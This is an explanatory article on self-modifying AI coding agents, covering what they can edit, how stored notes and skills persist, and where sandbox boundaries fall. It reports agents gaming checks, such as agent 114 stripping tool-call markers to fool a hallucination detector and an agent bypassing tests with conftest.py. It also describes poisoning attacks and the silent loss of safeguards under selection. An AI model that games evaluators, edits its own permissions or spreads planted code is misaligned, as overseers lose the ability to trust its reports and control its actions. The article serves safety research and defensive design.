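The harness added markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran, so that it could detect faked tool calls. A model that imitated the record would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text meant that it had faked a call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking code, because agents had gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

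One agent, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved how tool use was recorded, then tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial but honest solution.

Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. The second edit changed a few lines of coding_agent.py, which had recorded the name, input and result of each tool call under three markers. The new code recorded the same information in an ordinary data structure without the markers, and a comment in the code described this as a "structured format instead of text markers". The checker searched for the markers, found none and gave full marks, although the model could still invent tool calls.

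According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the change because the archive keeps a traceable record of every edit. Agent 114 scored higher than agent 96, so the score alone would have misled them.

The edit changed the agent's harness but not its weights. The checking code also stayed the same, and the agent could neither see nor alter it. Like the chess agent that makes the chess program report a win after every move, agent 114 changed the information that reached its evaluator. It could do so because the evaluator relied on a record that the agent's own code produced. If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, the agent could not have cheated this way, even by rewriting the rest of its harness.

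The edit doesn't show whether the model meant to cheat. The comment reads like a note about a tidier record, and the model couldn't see how the checker worked. But it disobeyed an explicit instruction to leave the markers alone.

### Better evidence for each edit

A single failed task is weak evidence about what is wrong with an agent. Suppose a task needs four parts of the harness to work, and the agent fails because one of them is faulty. An editor who sees only this failure can't tell which of the four is faulty. If the same fault makes the agent fail a second task that shares only that part with the first, the editor can narrow the cause to that part.

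Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, build their system on comparisons of this kind. It can ask an agent to edit itself in three ways:

- From one failure, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.
- From its own attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed. The agent looks for a pattern that the attempts share, or for a difference that explains the failure.
- From another agent's attempt at a task that it failed itself. The agent doesn't copy the other's source code. It tries to work out what the other did better and to build the same habit into its own harness.

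Liu and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model. An agent has L parts, of which d are faulty, and each task needs k working parts. The chance of success is ((L − d)/L)^k. With 20 parts, 5 faults and tasks that need 4 parts, the agent solves about 32% of tasks, and about 41% after one repair. They prove that an editor with comparative evidence is more likely to pick a faulty part, provided the comparison is sound. If two failures have different causes, comparing them could lead the editor to pick a part that works. Their simulations assume the size of this advantage, so they can't show how large it is for real models.

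In the experiments, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B initially scored 50.8% on Polyglot and reached 93.3% through changes to the harness alone. The same harness with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9%. Frozen weights may still limit what an agent can do, but the first harness had left much of Qwen's ability unused.

### An improvement procedure that agents can edit

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 looks for improvements by following instructions that the agents can't edit and that suit only programming. A follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes this part of the system editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that edits both the task agent and itself. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code in a given folder.

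Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and writing the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the typical score on new test tasks rose from 0 to 0.710 for the papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 for the robot. The first gain is exaggerated because the original agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. The Darwin Gödel Machine in its original form scored 0 on both kinds of task. After the researchers adapted its instructions by hand, it reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the remaining differences between the two systems were not statistically significant.

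Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They took meta agents from the finished runs, prevented them from changing, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that graded solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The original meta agent typically achieved no improvement, but meta agents that had edited themselves while working on papers and robots achieved an improvement of 0.630. Nearly all of this came from the meta agent, since transferring it without its task agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

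The advantage shrank when the agents had more time to keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and new ones scored 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Earlier experience helped the agents improve faster, but there is little evidence that it raised the level they could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and they don't claim to have shown a self-accelerating process.

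Hyperagents made some edits to the meta agent that nobody had asked for. They wrote code to compare scores across generations and set up memory files for their successors. One hyperagent noted that generation 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a successor should combine the two. Another added a check for one-sided answers. In one case, the system had been accepting 99% of papers, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after a correction.

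Even here, the agents could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also could not change how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues say they set these limits for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

In a side experiment, the researchers lifted one of the limits. The system at first chose parents at random, but the agents could rewrite the selection method. In every run, they replaced it with versions of a known formula that balances high scores against the value of trying neglected candidates. The average score over both kinds of task was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' methods and 0.532 with the researchers' own method, though none of these differences was significant. Agents can take over this part of the process, but the experiment gives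 no reason to expect them to do it better than people.

### Improvement without a score

Self-improvement does not require an evaluator that runs tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that never tests its new agents on programming tasks while it is changing them. It makes several edits to the same parent agent, has a model read the resulting code, and combines the compatible changes in one descendant. On 60 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, this raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took 8.8 times as long.

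ELITE still has fixed checks that a new agent runs, has the required connections to its tools and contains only permitted kinds of edit. When the researchers removed these checks, performance collapsed. An agent in this system has no task score to game during its development, but the checks don't measure how well or how safely it behaves.

### Changing the weights

Some systems do change the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, a model is given a new text and writes training examples based on it. A fixed training program then adjusts the model's weights to fit those examples. A second loop rewards the model for examples that led to better results, so it also learns to write better examples.

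This model writes text and a program it doesn't control carries out the remaining steps, so the model doesn't need a shell or permission to run its own programs.

Changes to weights are harder to inspect than changes to a harness. The researchers could see what agent 114 had done by comparing a few lines of code. An update to a model may change millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the model will behave. A reviewer can read the training examples, but they don't reveal every effect. For example, training on one subject can weaken performance on others (catastrophic forgetting).

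### What each system can write

In this table, "no" means that the part lies outside what the system's own edits are meant to reach.

| System | Weights | Harness | Instructions and memory | Improvement procedure | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: agents do the editing, but the diagnosis and the choice of parents are fixed | No, though one agent altered the record that the evaluator read |
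| Self-Improving Coding Agent | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: the agent does the editing, but the rule for choosing a version is fixed | No |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: agents do the editing, but the choice of agents and evidence is fixed | No |
| Hyperagents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the choice of parents in the main experiments | No |
| Self-Adapting Language Models | Yes, through a fixed training program | No | No | Partly: the model learns to write better training examples, but the training method is fixed | No |

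The four systems that edit their own harness are self-modifying in the ordinary sense. They need no special ability for this, because they edit it with the same tools they use to repair other people's software.

These experiments give much less evidence about whether the new agents are safe. SWE-bench and Polyglot measure whether a program passes its tests, so an edit that removed a request for human approval would not lower the score. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine and found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warn that selecting for benchmark scores could make unwanted behaviour worse over many generations.

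### Why the weights stay frozen

A coding agent could in principle change its own model, because weights are numbers in a file and a training program is a program like any other. The framework behind the Darwin Gödel Machine allows for agents that rewrite their own training scripts. Zhang and colleagues left this out because training a model takes a lot of computing power and would have made the system much more complicated. They also kept the method for choosing parent agents fixed to save computing power.

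The agents also had no access to the weights of Claude or o3-mini, so they could not have changed those weights even with an unlimited budget. In the Mendel Gödel Machine's experiments with Qwen, an open model, the weights were available, but the researchers chose to keep them frozen.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the evaluator out of the hyperagent's reach, and regard letting agents edit it as a subject for future research. Editing a test takes hardly any computing power, and a hyperagent could easily do it if it had access to the file.

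The limit on changing weights therefore comes partly from cost and partly from design, including decisions about who has access. Cheaper computing will weaken the cost barrier even if nobody decides to give agents more freedom. Permissions will remain in force until someone changes them or an agent finds a way around them.

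## Does it matter whether code an agent writes is kept and used again?

Saving code matters because one mistake in it can affect many later tasks, even when the agent can't change its weights or its harness. A script that an agent runs once and deletes may do lasting damage, such as erasing a file, but it has no further influence on the agent. If the agent saves the script and later sessions use it, the same error can recur for months.

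### A script and a saved helper

Suppose the coding agent has to sort some invoices by date. It writes a script that reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, but the invoices come from a British firm, so the date is 3 April. If the agent deletes the script when the session ends, one batch of invoices is in the wrong order. The next session starts without the script, and the agent may get the dates right.

Suppose the agent saves the script as dates.py in a folder that survives between sessions and adds "Use dates.py for all dates" to its memory file. A week later, the harness loads the memory file, the model follows the instruction, and a payment goes out on the wrong day. The weights and the harness haven't changed, but the model now receives different text and has another program to call.

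Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent with stored notes as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)]),

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of notes that the harness retrieves for it, θ is the weights and y is the output. Saving a note changes M, which can change y for every later task that retrieves the note, while θ stays fixed.

Whether the saved helper counts as self-modification depends on the definition:

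| Definition of self-modification | Script the agent deletes | Helper that later sessions use |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to make any change to one's source code at any time | No | No |
| Any internal change that alters later behaviour | Yes, if its output affects the rest of the session | Yes |
| A change of policy, as Everitt and colleagues use the word | No | No, because the same policy takes the whole history as its input |
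| A lasting change that comes from experience, as Gao and colleagues require | No | Yes |

In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if its updates outlast the episode in which it made them. A change to long-term memory or tools meets this requirement even if the model's weights stay fixed, but adaptation within one session does not. Saving one helper function isn't enough to make an agent self-evolving, because the process must also repeat without human intervention.

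If self-modification means changing the code or instructions that determine one's own later behaviour, an agent that writes helper code modifies itself once its later sessions use that code. A rule that protected only the model's weights and the harness would still allow this.

### An illustration: a 1% error rate

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of producing a flawed helper, and the agent keeps every helper. After 100 sessions, the chance that the library holds at least one flawed helper is

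1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Without storage, the agent makes just as many mistakes, but each session carries only its own 1% risk, so a flaw affects an average of one of the 100 sessions. With storage, if every session uses the whole library, an average of about 37 of the 100 sessions use a flawed helper.

The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, so a flaw in one helper doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the next. This is doubtful when the same model writes them all. A model that misunderstands dates might write ten flawed date helpers and no other flawed ones. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes a library with no flaws more likely, but a library with one flaw will probably have several. If the agent uses old helpers as patterns for new ones, the chance of a first flaw stays the same, but it can copy that flaw into them.

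A reviewer who catches nine in ten flawed helpers before the agent stores them reduces the 63% to about 9.5%. Deleting every helper after ten sessions gives almost the same figure, 9.6%, but the agent also loses its sound helpers and has to write them again. Deletion doesn't help if the agent has already copied the flaw into a newer helper.

### Notes from harmless work

Stored notes can make an agent less safe even when each note is harmless. Zhao and colleagues let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful instructions while the harness supplied the three most relevant notes at each step. All seven models became less safe. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web tasks with notes, up from 37% without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 22%, up from 17%.

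A longer prompt didn't cause the change. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length, the figures were 38% and 17%. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents even less safe. The agents' safety did not recover in runs of 800 steps.

No agent in this experiment edited its weights or its harness. The content of the notes caused the damage, and storing the notes led to their use in situations they did not suit. Pasting the same notes into the prompt by hand would presumably have the same result.

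In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself have unintended, harmful results. They tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, before and after it summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before, and 54.4% with those lessons in its prompt, while the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

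A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's safety was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in which the agent's memory held misleading precedents. The models made no unsafe choices without the memory, but with it they made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average. Since the researchers wrote the precedents, the result shows how readily models follow bad examples, but not how often agents would collect such examples themselves.

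### Changed weights, reused tools and edited workflows

The similarly named SEAgent is a different system, which practised on a curriculum that it generated itself and changed its weights through that training. Shao and colleagues found that it became less safe after this training in most of the risk categories of RiOSWorld, a safety test for agents that operate a computer. It carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. The decline is therefore evidence about self-training, not about stored tools or notes. Persistence still matters here, because the new weights affect every later task.

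To test stored tools, the researchers used 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it on a similar task with a hidden security risk. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. That total includes 34.5% of second tasks where the tool itself had a flaw and 31% where the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

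These figures don't show how much of the harm came from storing code, since an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistake. But reuse can also create new problems. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

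An edited workflow can also make an agent less safe. After a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds trying to improve a coding agent's workflow, the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers to each request and combined them in a final step, which sometimes favoured the most detailed answer even when it was the most harmful. The agent became less safe because of this change to its harness, which then remained in use.

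### Poisoned practice tasks

The changes described so far were accidental, but Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied deliberate poisoning in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson about compilers, which translate programs into instructions a processor can run. Thompson described a compiler altered to insert a hidden flaw into other programs. When someone used it to compile a clean new version of the compiler, it inserted the alteration into that version too. Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker could do something similar to a self-modifying coding agent by supplying only the practice tasks it uses to improve itself.

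The researchers tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, which all edit their own harness. The poisoned tasks rewarded code that skipped checking a website's identity, a check that protects users from anyone intercepting the connection. The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each. None of these tasks called for skipping the check. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 for each run.

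| Agent and model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | None reported |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
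| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | None reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is less vulnerable than the successful runs suggest. Its original prompt asks for general improvements and discourages fixes for particular tasks, and early tests with that prompt produced no tool that could carry the flaw. The researchers then rewrote the prompt, which an attacker who controlled only the practice tasks could not do. The other two systems were vulnerable with their original prompts.

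The flaw also appeared in larger tasks where a web connection was incidental. The contaminated agents wrote 10 to 15 insecure solutions out of 15, while the original agents wrote none.

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it continue to evolve on other tasks. After clean practice tasks, 28 to 30 of each agent's 30 solutions were still insecure. After a general security benchmark, to which the researchers had added a task on the missing check, 27 to 30 were insecure. Code that skips the check still passes ordinary tests, so clean tasks gave the agents no reason to remove the flaw. Tasks the researchers designed around this flaw worked better, leaving 8 insecure solutions for the Darwin Gödel Machine and none for the other two agents.

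In this study, self-editing and persistence both played a part, because the agents wrote the flaw into their own tools or instructions and later versions inherited it. But keeping a flawed tool didn't always lead to insecure solutions. In one run with gpt-oss-120b, the agent kept a tool that produced insecure code by default but never called it, and all 30 of its solutions were secure. The experiments also don't show that the agents needed access to their harness, since the same instructions in a memory file might have had the same effect.

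### Harmful skills that agents copy

An agent can spread harmful code without editing its harness. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents with a shared library of skills, which are programs that agents write and store for later use. For each task, the harness showed the agent the five best-matching skills, and the agent could write a new one. The researchers placed eight harmful skills among 232 ordinary ones, replacing the damaging code with harmless stand-ins.

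The agents never called the planted skills, but they used them as examples and copied the harmful part into skills of their own. On 153 programming tasks, the six models added a new harmful skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of cases. These rates were 18.3 to 32 percentage points higher than in a control with the harmful parts removed. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9 times as many harmful skills as the researchers had planted.

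To test persistence, Wu and colleagues removed the planted skills after an initial round and ran five more. In each round, newly written skills replaced half of the library. Qwen3-Coder-Next was still adding a harmful skill on 68% of tasks in round five, and Gemma 4 on 29.4%. Devstral's rate held steady and gpt-oss-120b's declined slowly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to their baseline rates immediately.

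The researchers explain the spread with a formula like those that epidemiologists use for infections:

ρ = c · q · φ.

Here c is the chance that an agent copies the harmful part of a skill it sees, q is the average number of times the harness retrieves that skill in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that remain in the library. Their product, ρ = cqφ, is the average number of harmful skills that each harmful skill leads to in the next round. The harmful code can keep spreading if ρ is above 1 and dies out if ρ is below 1. With invented values of c = 0.5, q = 6 and φ = 0.5, ρ is 1.5. If the harness retrieved the skill twice a round instead, ρ would be 0.5.

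The formula wrongly predicted that harmful code would keep spreading with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied it more readily than any other model. The model's new skills suited only a narrow range of tasks and competed with one another for the five places, so the harness seldom retrieved them.

The harmful scripts could spread in these experiments only because they were kept in a library. The agents changed neither their weights nor their harness, so without the library each script would have affected only the session in which an agent ran it. With some models, removing the attacker's originals did not stop the spread once agents had made copies.

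### A stored program that used to be safe

A sound program can also become dangerous when circumstances change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that must check whether an action has permission. Some edits saved time by storing the answer and checking again only when the permission's version number changed. The programs with these edits passed every test.

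The researchers then changed the rules so that a permission could be withdrawn elsewhere in the system without changing its version number. Programs that relied on the stored answer kept acting after they had lost permission. The original program checked every time and remained correct.

In each of 48 runs, the researchers chose a program from that run's archive in two ways. Using old test scores, they chose an unsafe program in 22 runs, although each of those archives also contained a correct one. When they retested the programs under the new rules and used the new scores, they chose a correct program in every run. Further tests with unfamiliar combinations of events still found unsafe behaviour in six of the selected programs.

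This comparison isolates the effect of persistence better than the other studies do, because the archive held the same programs in both cases. An edit had made the program vulnerable to the new rules, but the system kept using it only because its old score was still on record.

Unsafe programs can also stay in use because some systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails its tests, even if the current program has failed too. Zhang and colleagues found 14 such cases in one experiment. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while returning to the original restored safety.

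### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A four-line instruction not to copy suspicious boilerplate worked much better in experiments by Wu and colleagues. It reduced the rate of new harmful skills to 1.8% or less in the main tests and to 6.7% in the worst case, with no statistically significant drop in completed tasks. The rate at which agents copied harmless helper code also fell, by up to 11.7 percentage points. However, this protection depends on the model following the instruction.

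Adding examples of refusals to the memory also helps. Zhao and colleagues found that it largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents refused too often and so completed fewer harmless tasks. Repairing changed weights is harder. Shao and colleagues gave one model additional safety training after it trained itself, but this required extra computing and raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

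Review before storage works only if the reviewer puts safety ahead of the score. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's panel of three model reviewers approved the insecure instructions. Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer told to veto unsafe changes. It approved the first insecure change because the practice tasks seemed to require it, and half of the agent's solutions were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer demanded a safer version, and all the solutions were secure. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that supervision by an outside language model reduced accumulated errors and the loss of safety. Occasional supervision provided nearly all the benefit and used an acceptable amount of computing.

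Automatic scanners were less dependable. One scanner caught 85% of the harmful skills that agents had written, but it also flagged 19% of the harmless ones. After a small rewrite of the harmful code, it caught 7%.

Wu and colleagues also propose a quarantine in which agents can't retrieve a new skill until a human curator has signed it. If nobody can forge the signature or get around the curator, copied code can't spread from one agent-written skill to the next, whichever model the agent uses. A harmful skill already in the approved library can still do damage. The curator's work also takes time, and agents can't use their new skills until it is done.

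Retesting and rollback can preserve many benefits of self-improvement. In the permission experiments, Zhang and colleagues returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, or paused the system if none did. Every run in the main study ended with a fully correct program, and the average saving in running costs was over 43%. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if the program runs only a few times.

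Starting repairs from the original program also helped. In a comparison of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of edits to the failed version, but only one was unsafe when the editor worked from the original.

A rollback must cover everything that later sessions load. dates.py and the instruction to use it would still be there if the owners of the coding agent restored only its harness.

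## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox, which is an enforced boundary around a running program, can prevent a bad change to an agent, whereas a rollback repairs the agent afterwards. The sandbox prevents the change only if the files that determine the agent's later behaviour are outside the boundary or are deleted when the session ends. It does not restrict what people and other programs do with the agent's results.

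### How isolation works

A process is a running program. Each process has its own working memory and must send a request to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. The kernel grants or refuses the request based on the account the process runs under. If the coding agent's harness and shell are separate processes, the shell won't overwrite the harness's working memory by accident. But if they share an account, the shell can edit the harness's file on disk, and the edited version will run the next time somebody starts the harness.

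A container gives a group of processes its own files, process list and network connections. HyperAgents, the software behind the hyperagent experiments, uses Docker, a common program for running containers. According to a HyperAgents documentation page, code in the container can't inspect or stop processes on the host computer, and it can reach the host's files only in folders that somebody has deliberately shared. HyperAgents deletes the container after each generation, so leftovers from a failed agent can't affect the next one.

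All the containers on a computer normally use the same kernel. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs sandboxes for training AI agents, lists this shared kernel among the things its containers don't protect. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still controls only the imitation. A program called gVisor offers a compromise by handling a container's requests in a substitute kernel, and few reach the real one.

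Owners can also restrict what they put inside these walls. Each measure has a different effect on the coding agent:

| Measure | What it puts out of the agent's reach | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process with its own account | The harness's memory and files | Change anything that the shell's account may change |
| Container | The harness, the instruction file and the test suite, unless somebody shares their folders | Change the project and the memory file, and send requests to the shared kernel |
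| Virtual machine | The same files, and the kernel of the computer that runs the harness | Change everything inside the virtual machine, including its kernel |
| Read-only files | Instructions or tests that the agent has to read but should not change | Copy the text and edit the copy |
| No network | Rented servers, model services and every other computer | Leave text and files for somebody to collect |
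| No credentials | Accounts that need a password or key, such as the team's live website | Write a program that would use the key if it had one |
| Limits on time and spending | Endless processes and large bills for model use | Anything that fits within the limit |

The weights need none of these measures, because they are already out of reach on the model provider's server.

### A calculator with one output

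Imagine a sandbox with no faults and no network connection, which its owners erase after every session. They put in a request and some files, x, and take out one result, y. Whatever programs the agent runs in between, the outside world receives only

y = F(x),

where F depends on the weights and the harness. The agent may replace its shell or write a new harness during the session, but those changes disappear with the container. Running code in this sandbox is therefore close to arbitrary calculation.

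Now suppose that the owners keep the memory file m from one session to the next. In session t, the agent receives m(t) and leaves behind m(t+1):

(y(t), m(t+1)) = F(x(t), m(t)).

F is still the same, but the agent can now influence its later behaviour through m. If the harness H is also inside the sandbox and survives, the agent can change F itself:

(y(t), m(t+1), H(t+1)) = F_H(t)(x(t), m(t)).

The agent can run the same programs in all three cases. The cases differ only in which files the owners keep and load again. Whether a system that writes code can modify itself therefore depends on where the sandbox's boundary is and what is kept inside it. An engineer can determine both without deciding whether running code is "really" self-modification.

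### Three places for the boundary

If the harness and test suite are inside the sandbox, in writable folders that persist between runs, the agent can remove the harness's approval step and change a test so that a faulty repair passes. The sandbox still protects the rest of the computer. The owner can truthfully say that the agent runs in a sandbox, even though nothing prevents it from rewriting itself.

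This arrangement also gives the agent a network connection and a key to the model service, because the harness needs both to call the model. With them, the agent could start a second agent without the harness's limits. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, reduces the risk from the network connection by blocking every address except that of the model service. A program outside the container can reduce the risk from the key by adding the key to each request, so that it never enters the container.

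Self-rewriting agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine need write access to their harness. If only the test suite is kept outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach it, people can still measure the results. But the evaluator has to take some input from a place the agent controls.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system that gives agents an administrator's shell in a gVisor sandbox and treats everything inside the sandbox as untrustworthy. An agent could replace the standard tool for listing files with one that hides its changes, so a checking program that uses that tool in the sandbox could miss them. Checksums, which are short fingerprints of files, don't help if the program that computes them is in the same sandbox. A server outside the sandbox therefore fetches a list of the important files and when each was last changed, and compares it with a list from the start of the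 session.

SplitBench, the system in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), uses three separate environments. The agent works in the first. The second compares the folders meant for the agent's work with the original versions and collects the changed files, and the third evaluates those files. Nothing else is transferred, so altered tests, replaced tools and programs that are still running stay in the first environment. The agent stops before the evaluation begins and never sees the test questions. The program it wrote receives them but can't send them back.

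This placement protects the score but not the limits in the harness, which the tests may not cover.

In the coding agent's basic arrangement, the harness and the model are both outside the sandbox. The agent can't change the approval step or the tests, and its container needs no network connection because the harness calls the model from outside. The agent also can't improve its own harness, so the owners miss any improvement they don't make themselves. It can still write to its memory file and to the project, and either may contain something the harness acts on.

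### A settings file in the wrong folder

Many harnesses read extra instructions and settings from the project folder. Suppose one of these files, permissions.txt, lists the commands that the coding agent can run without approval. The harness is safely outside the container, but the list is in the folder that the agent is supposed to edit. If the agent adds the command for deleting files, the unchanged harness will let it delete them without approval. As with plan.txt in the seven-line loop, the agent can change what a protected program does by editing an unprotected file. It might do this without meaning any harm, since the list looks like any other project file and waiting for approval slows the work down.

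Evaluators can make the same mistake. One agent that used Sandman's service bypassed its tests with a file called conftest.py, which a common Python testing program loads automatically from the project. The service now excludes such files from the agent's patch and restores the official tests before grading. In sudo L7, the grader is a language model that ignores any instructions for AI agents it finds in the workspace. The step that collects the agent's changes also ignores the project's settings for Git, the program that records versions of the code, because those settings could hide an edit.

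One solution is to keep the settings somewhere the agent can't write to. Another is to let the project's file, permissions.txt, take permissions away but never add any. The owners list the actions they allow in a separate file that the agent can't write to, and the harness permits only actions that both files allow. Nothing the agent writes in permissions.txt can then add an action that the owners' file doesn't allow.

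*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that rewrite their harness: a new version may never have broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. If Aₙ is what version n may do, then

Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ A₀,

so a long series of small changes can't add up to a permission that the original lacked. The program that enforces the rule must itself be outside the harness, or a new version could remove it.

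### Safeguards that the agent can edit

There is a further reason to keep safeguards out of editable code. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that such safeguards face the same selection pressure as the code around them:

1. A safety check takes time or blocks some actions that would have raised the agent's score.
2. A version of the agent without the check therefore scores slightly higher.
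3. The selection process keeps the version with the higher score.
4. Later versions inherit the code without the check.

Selection can remove a safeguard even if no version of the agent intends to remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent solves 63 of 100 tasks without an approval step but only 60 with it, because waiting for approval makes it run out of time on 3. A program that selects for solved tasks will select the version without the approval step.

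Safeguards can also be lost gradually. According to Lin and colleagues, comparing each generation with the one before may show nothing unusual, while comparing across ten generations shows that no working safeguard remains. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this kind of decline in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*. If each accepted change may lower performance on an old task by up to ε, n changes may lower it by up to nε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.03 per change allows a fall of up to 0.3 after ten changes. Also comparing every candidate with the original version would expose the decline.

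To support their wider case, Lin and colleagues tested two open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes has a background process that turns conversations into stored skills, which its security scanner doesn't check by default. The researchers prepared 40 attacks and ran each three times. All 40 left something harmful in storage when they went through the background process. The scanner did run on the ordinary installation route, but it stopped only one attack there. OpenClaw, which requires approval before it stores what it has learned, stopped all 40.

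This is good evidence that a check has to cover every route into storage, but not that selection removes safeguards, because the safeguard was already off and nobody ran the assistants through many generations. The closest thing to a direct observation of selection removing a safeguard is the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect false claims of tool use. Selection could still plausibly remove safeguards that lower the score, but nobody has measured how quickly. If a safeguard raises the score, as a check for broken code often does, selection will tend to keep it.

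Wei and colleagues propose a rule that applies whatever selection does: "creating capabilities must not confer authority." If the coding agent writes refund.py, a program that refunds customers, the agent gains a new capability. But the program can't issue refunds without a key to the payment service, and writing it should not help the agent get that key. Wei and colleagues recommend that people grant only the permissions a task needs, and only for a limited time.

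Owners also have to consider how permissions combine. Lin and colleagues point out that a tool for reading files and a tool for sending email may each be acceptable alone, but together they can let an agent send private files to a stranger. A sandbox that allows both actions allows every program that combines them, including programs the agent hasn't written yet.

### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a working system from October 2026 that puts most of these principles into practice. The system is a research agent that searches for solutions to scientific problems and can propose changes to its own harness. Its code has two parts. The "genome" contains the prompts, tools, stored skills and notes, and the procedure for improving them. The "kernel" (not the operating system's kernel) contains the scoring programs, the archive of earlier versions, the budget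 and the rules for accepting changes. Agents can propose changes to anything in the genome, but no agent can write to the kernel.

The agents work in containers that normally have no network connection and never hold the kernel's files, passwords or hidden test data. The kernel runs the scoring programs in a separate sandbox and records the agents' tool calls itself, so an agent can't improve its score by misreporting what it did. Each run also has a spending limit, usually $4, which the kernel checks before every call to the model. Ganesan added the limit after a single run cost $7.15.

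A change to the genome has to pass several checks:

1. An agent proposes one limited edit, with the evidence for it and a prediction of what it will fix.
2. The kernel rejects the edit if it affects more than 12 files or changes a single byte of the kernel's own files.
3. The kernel tests the new version on three programming tasks that are available during development and two that it holds back.
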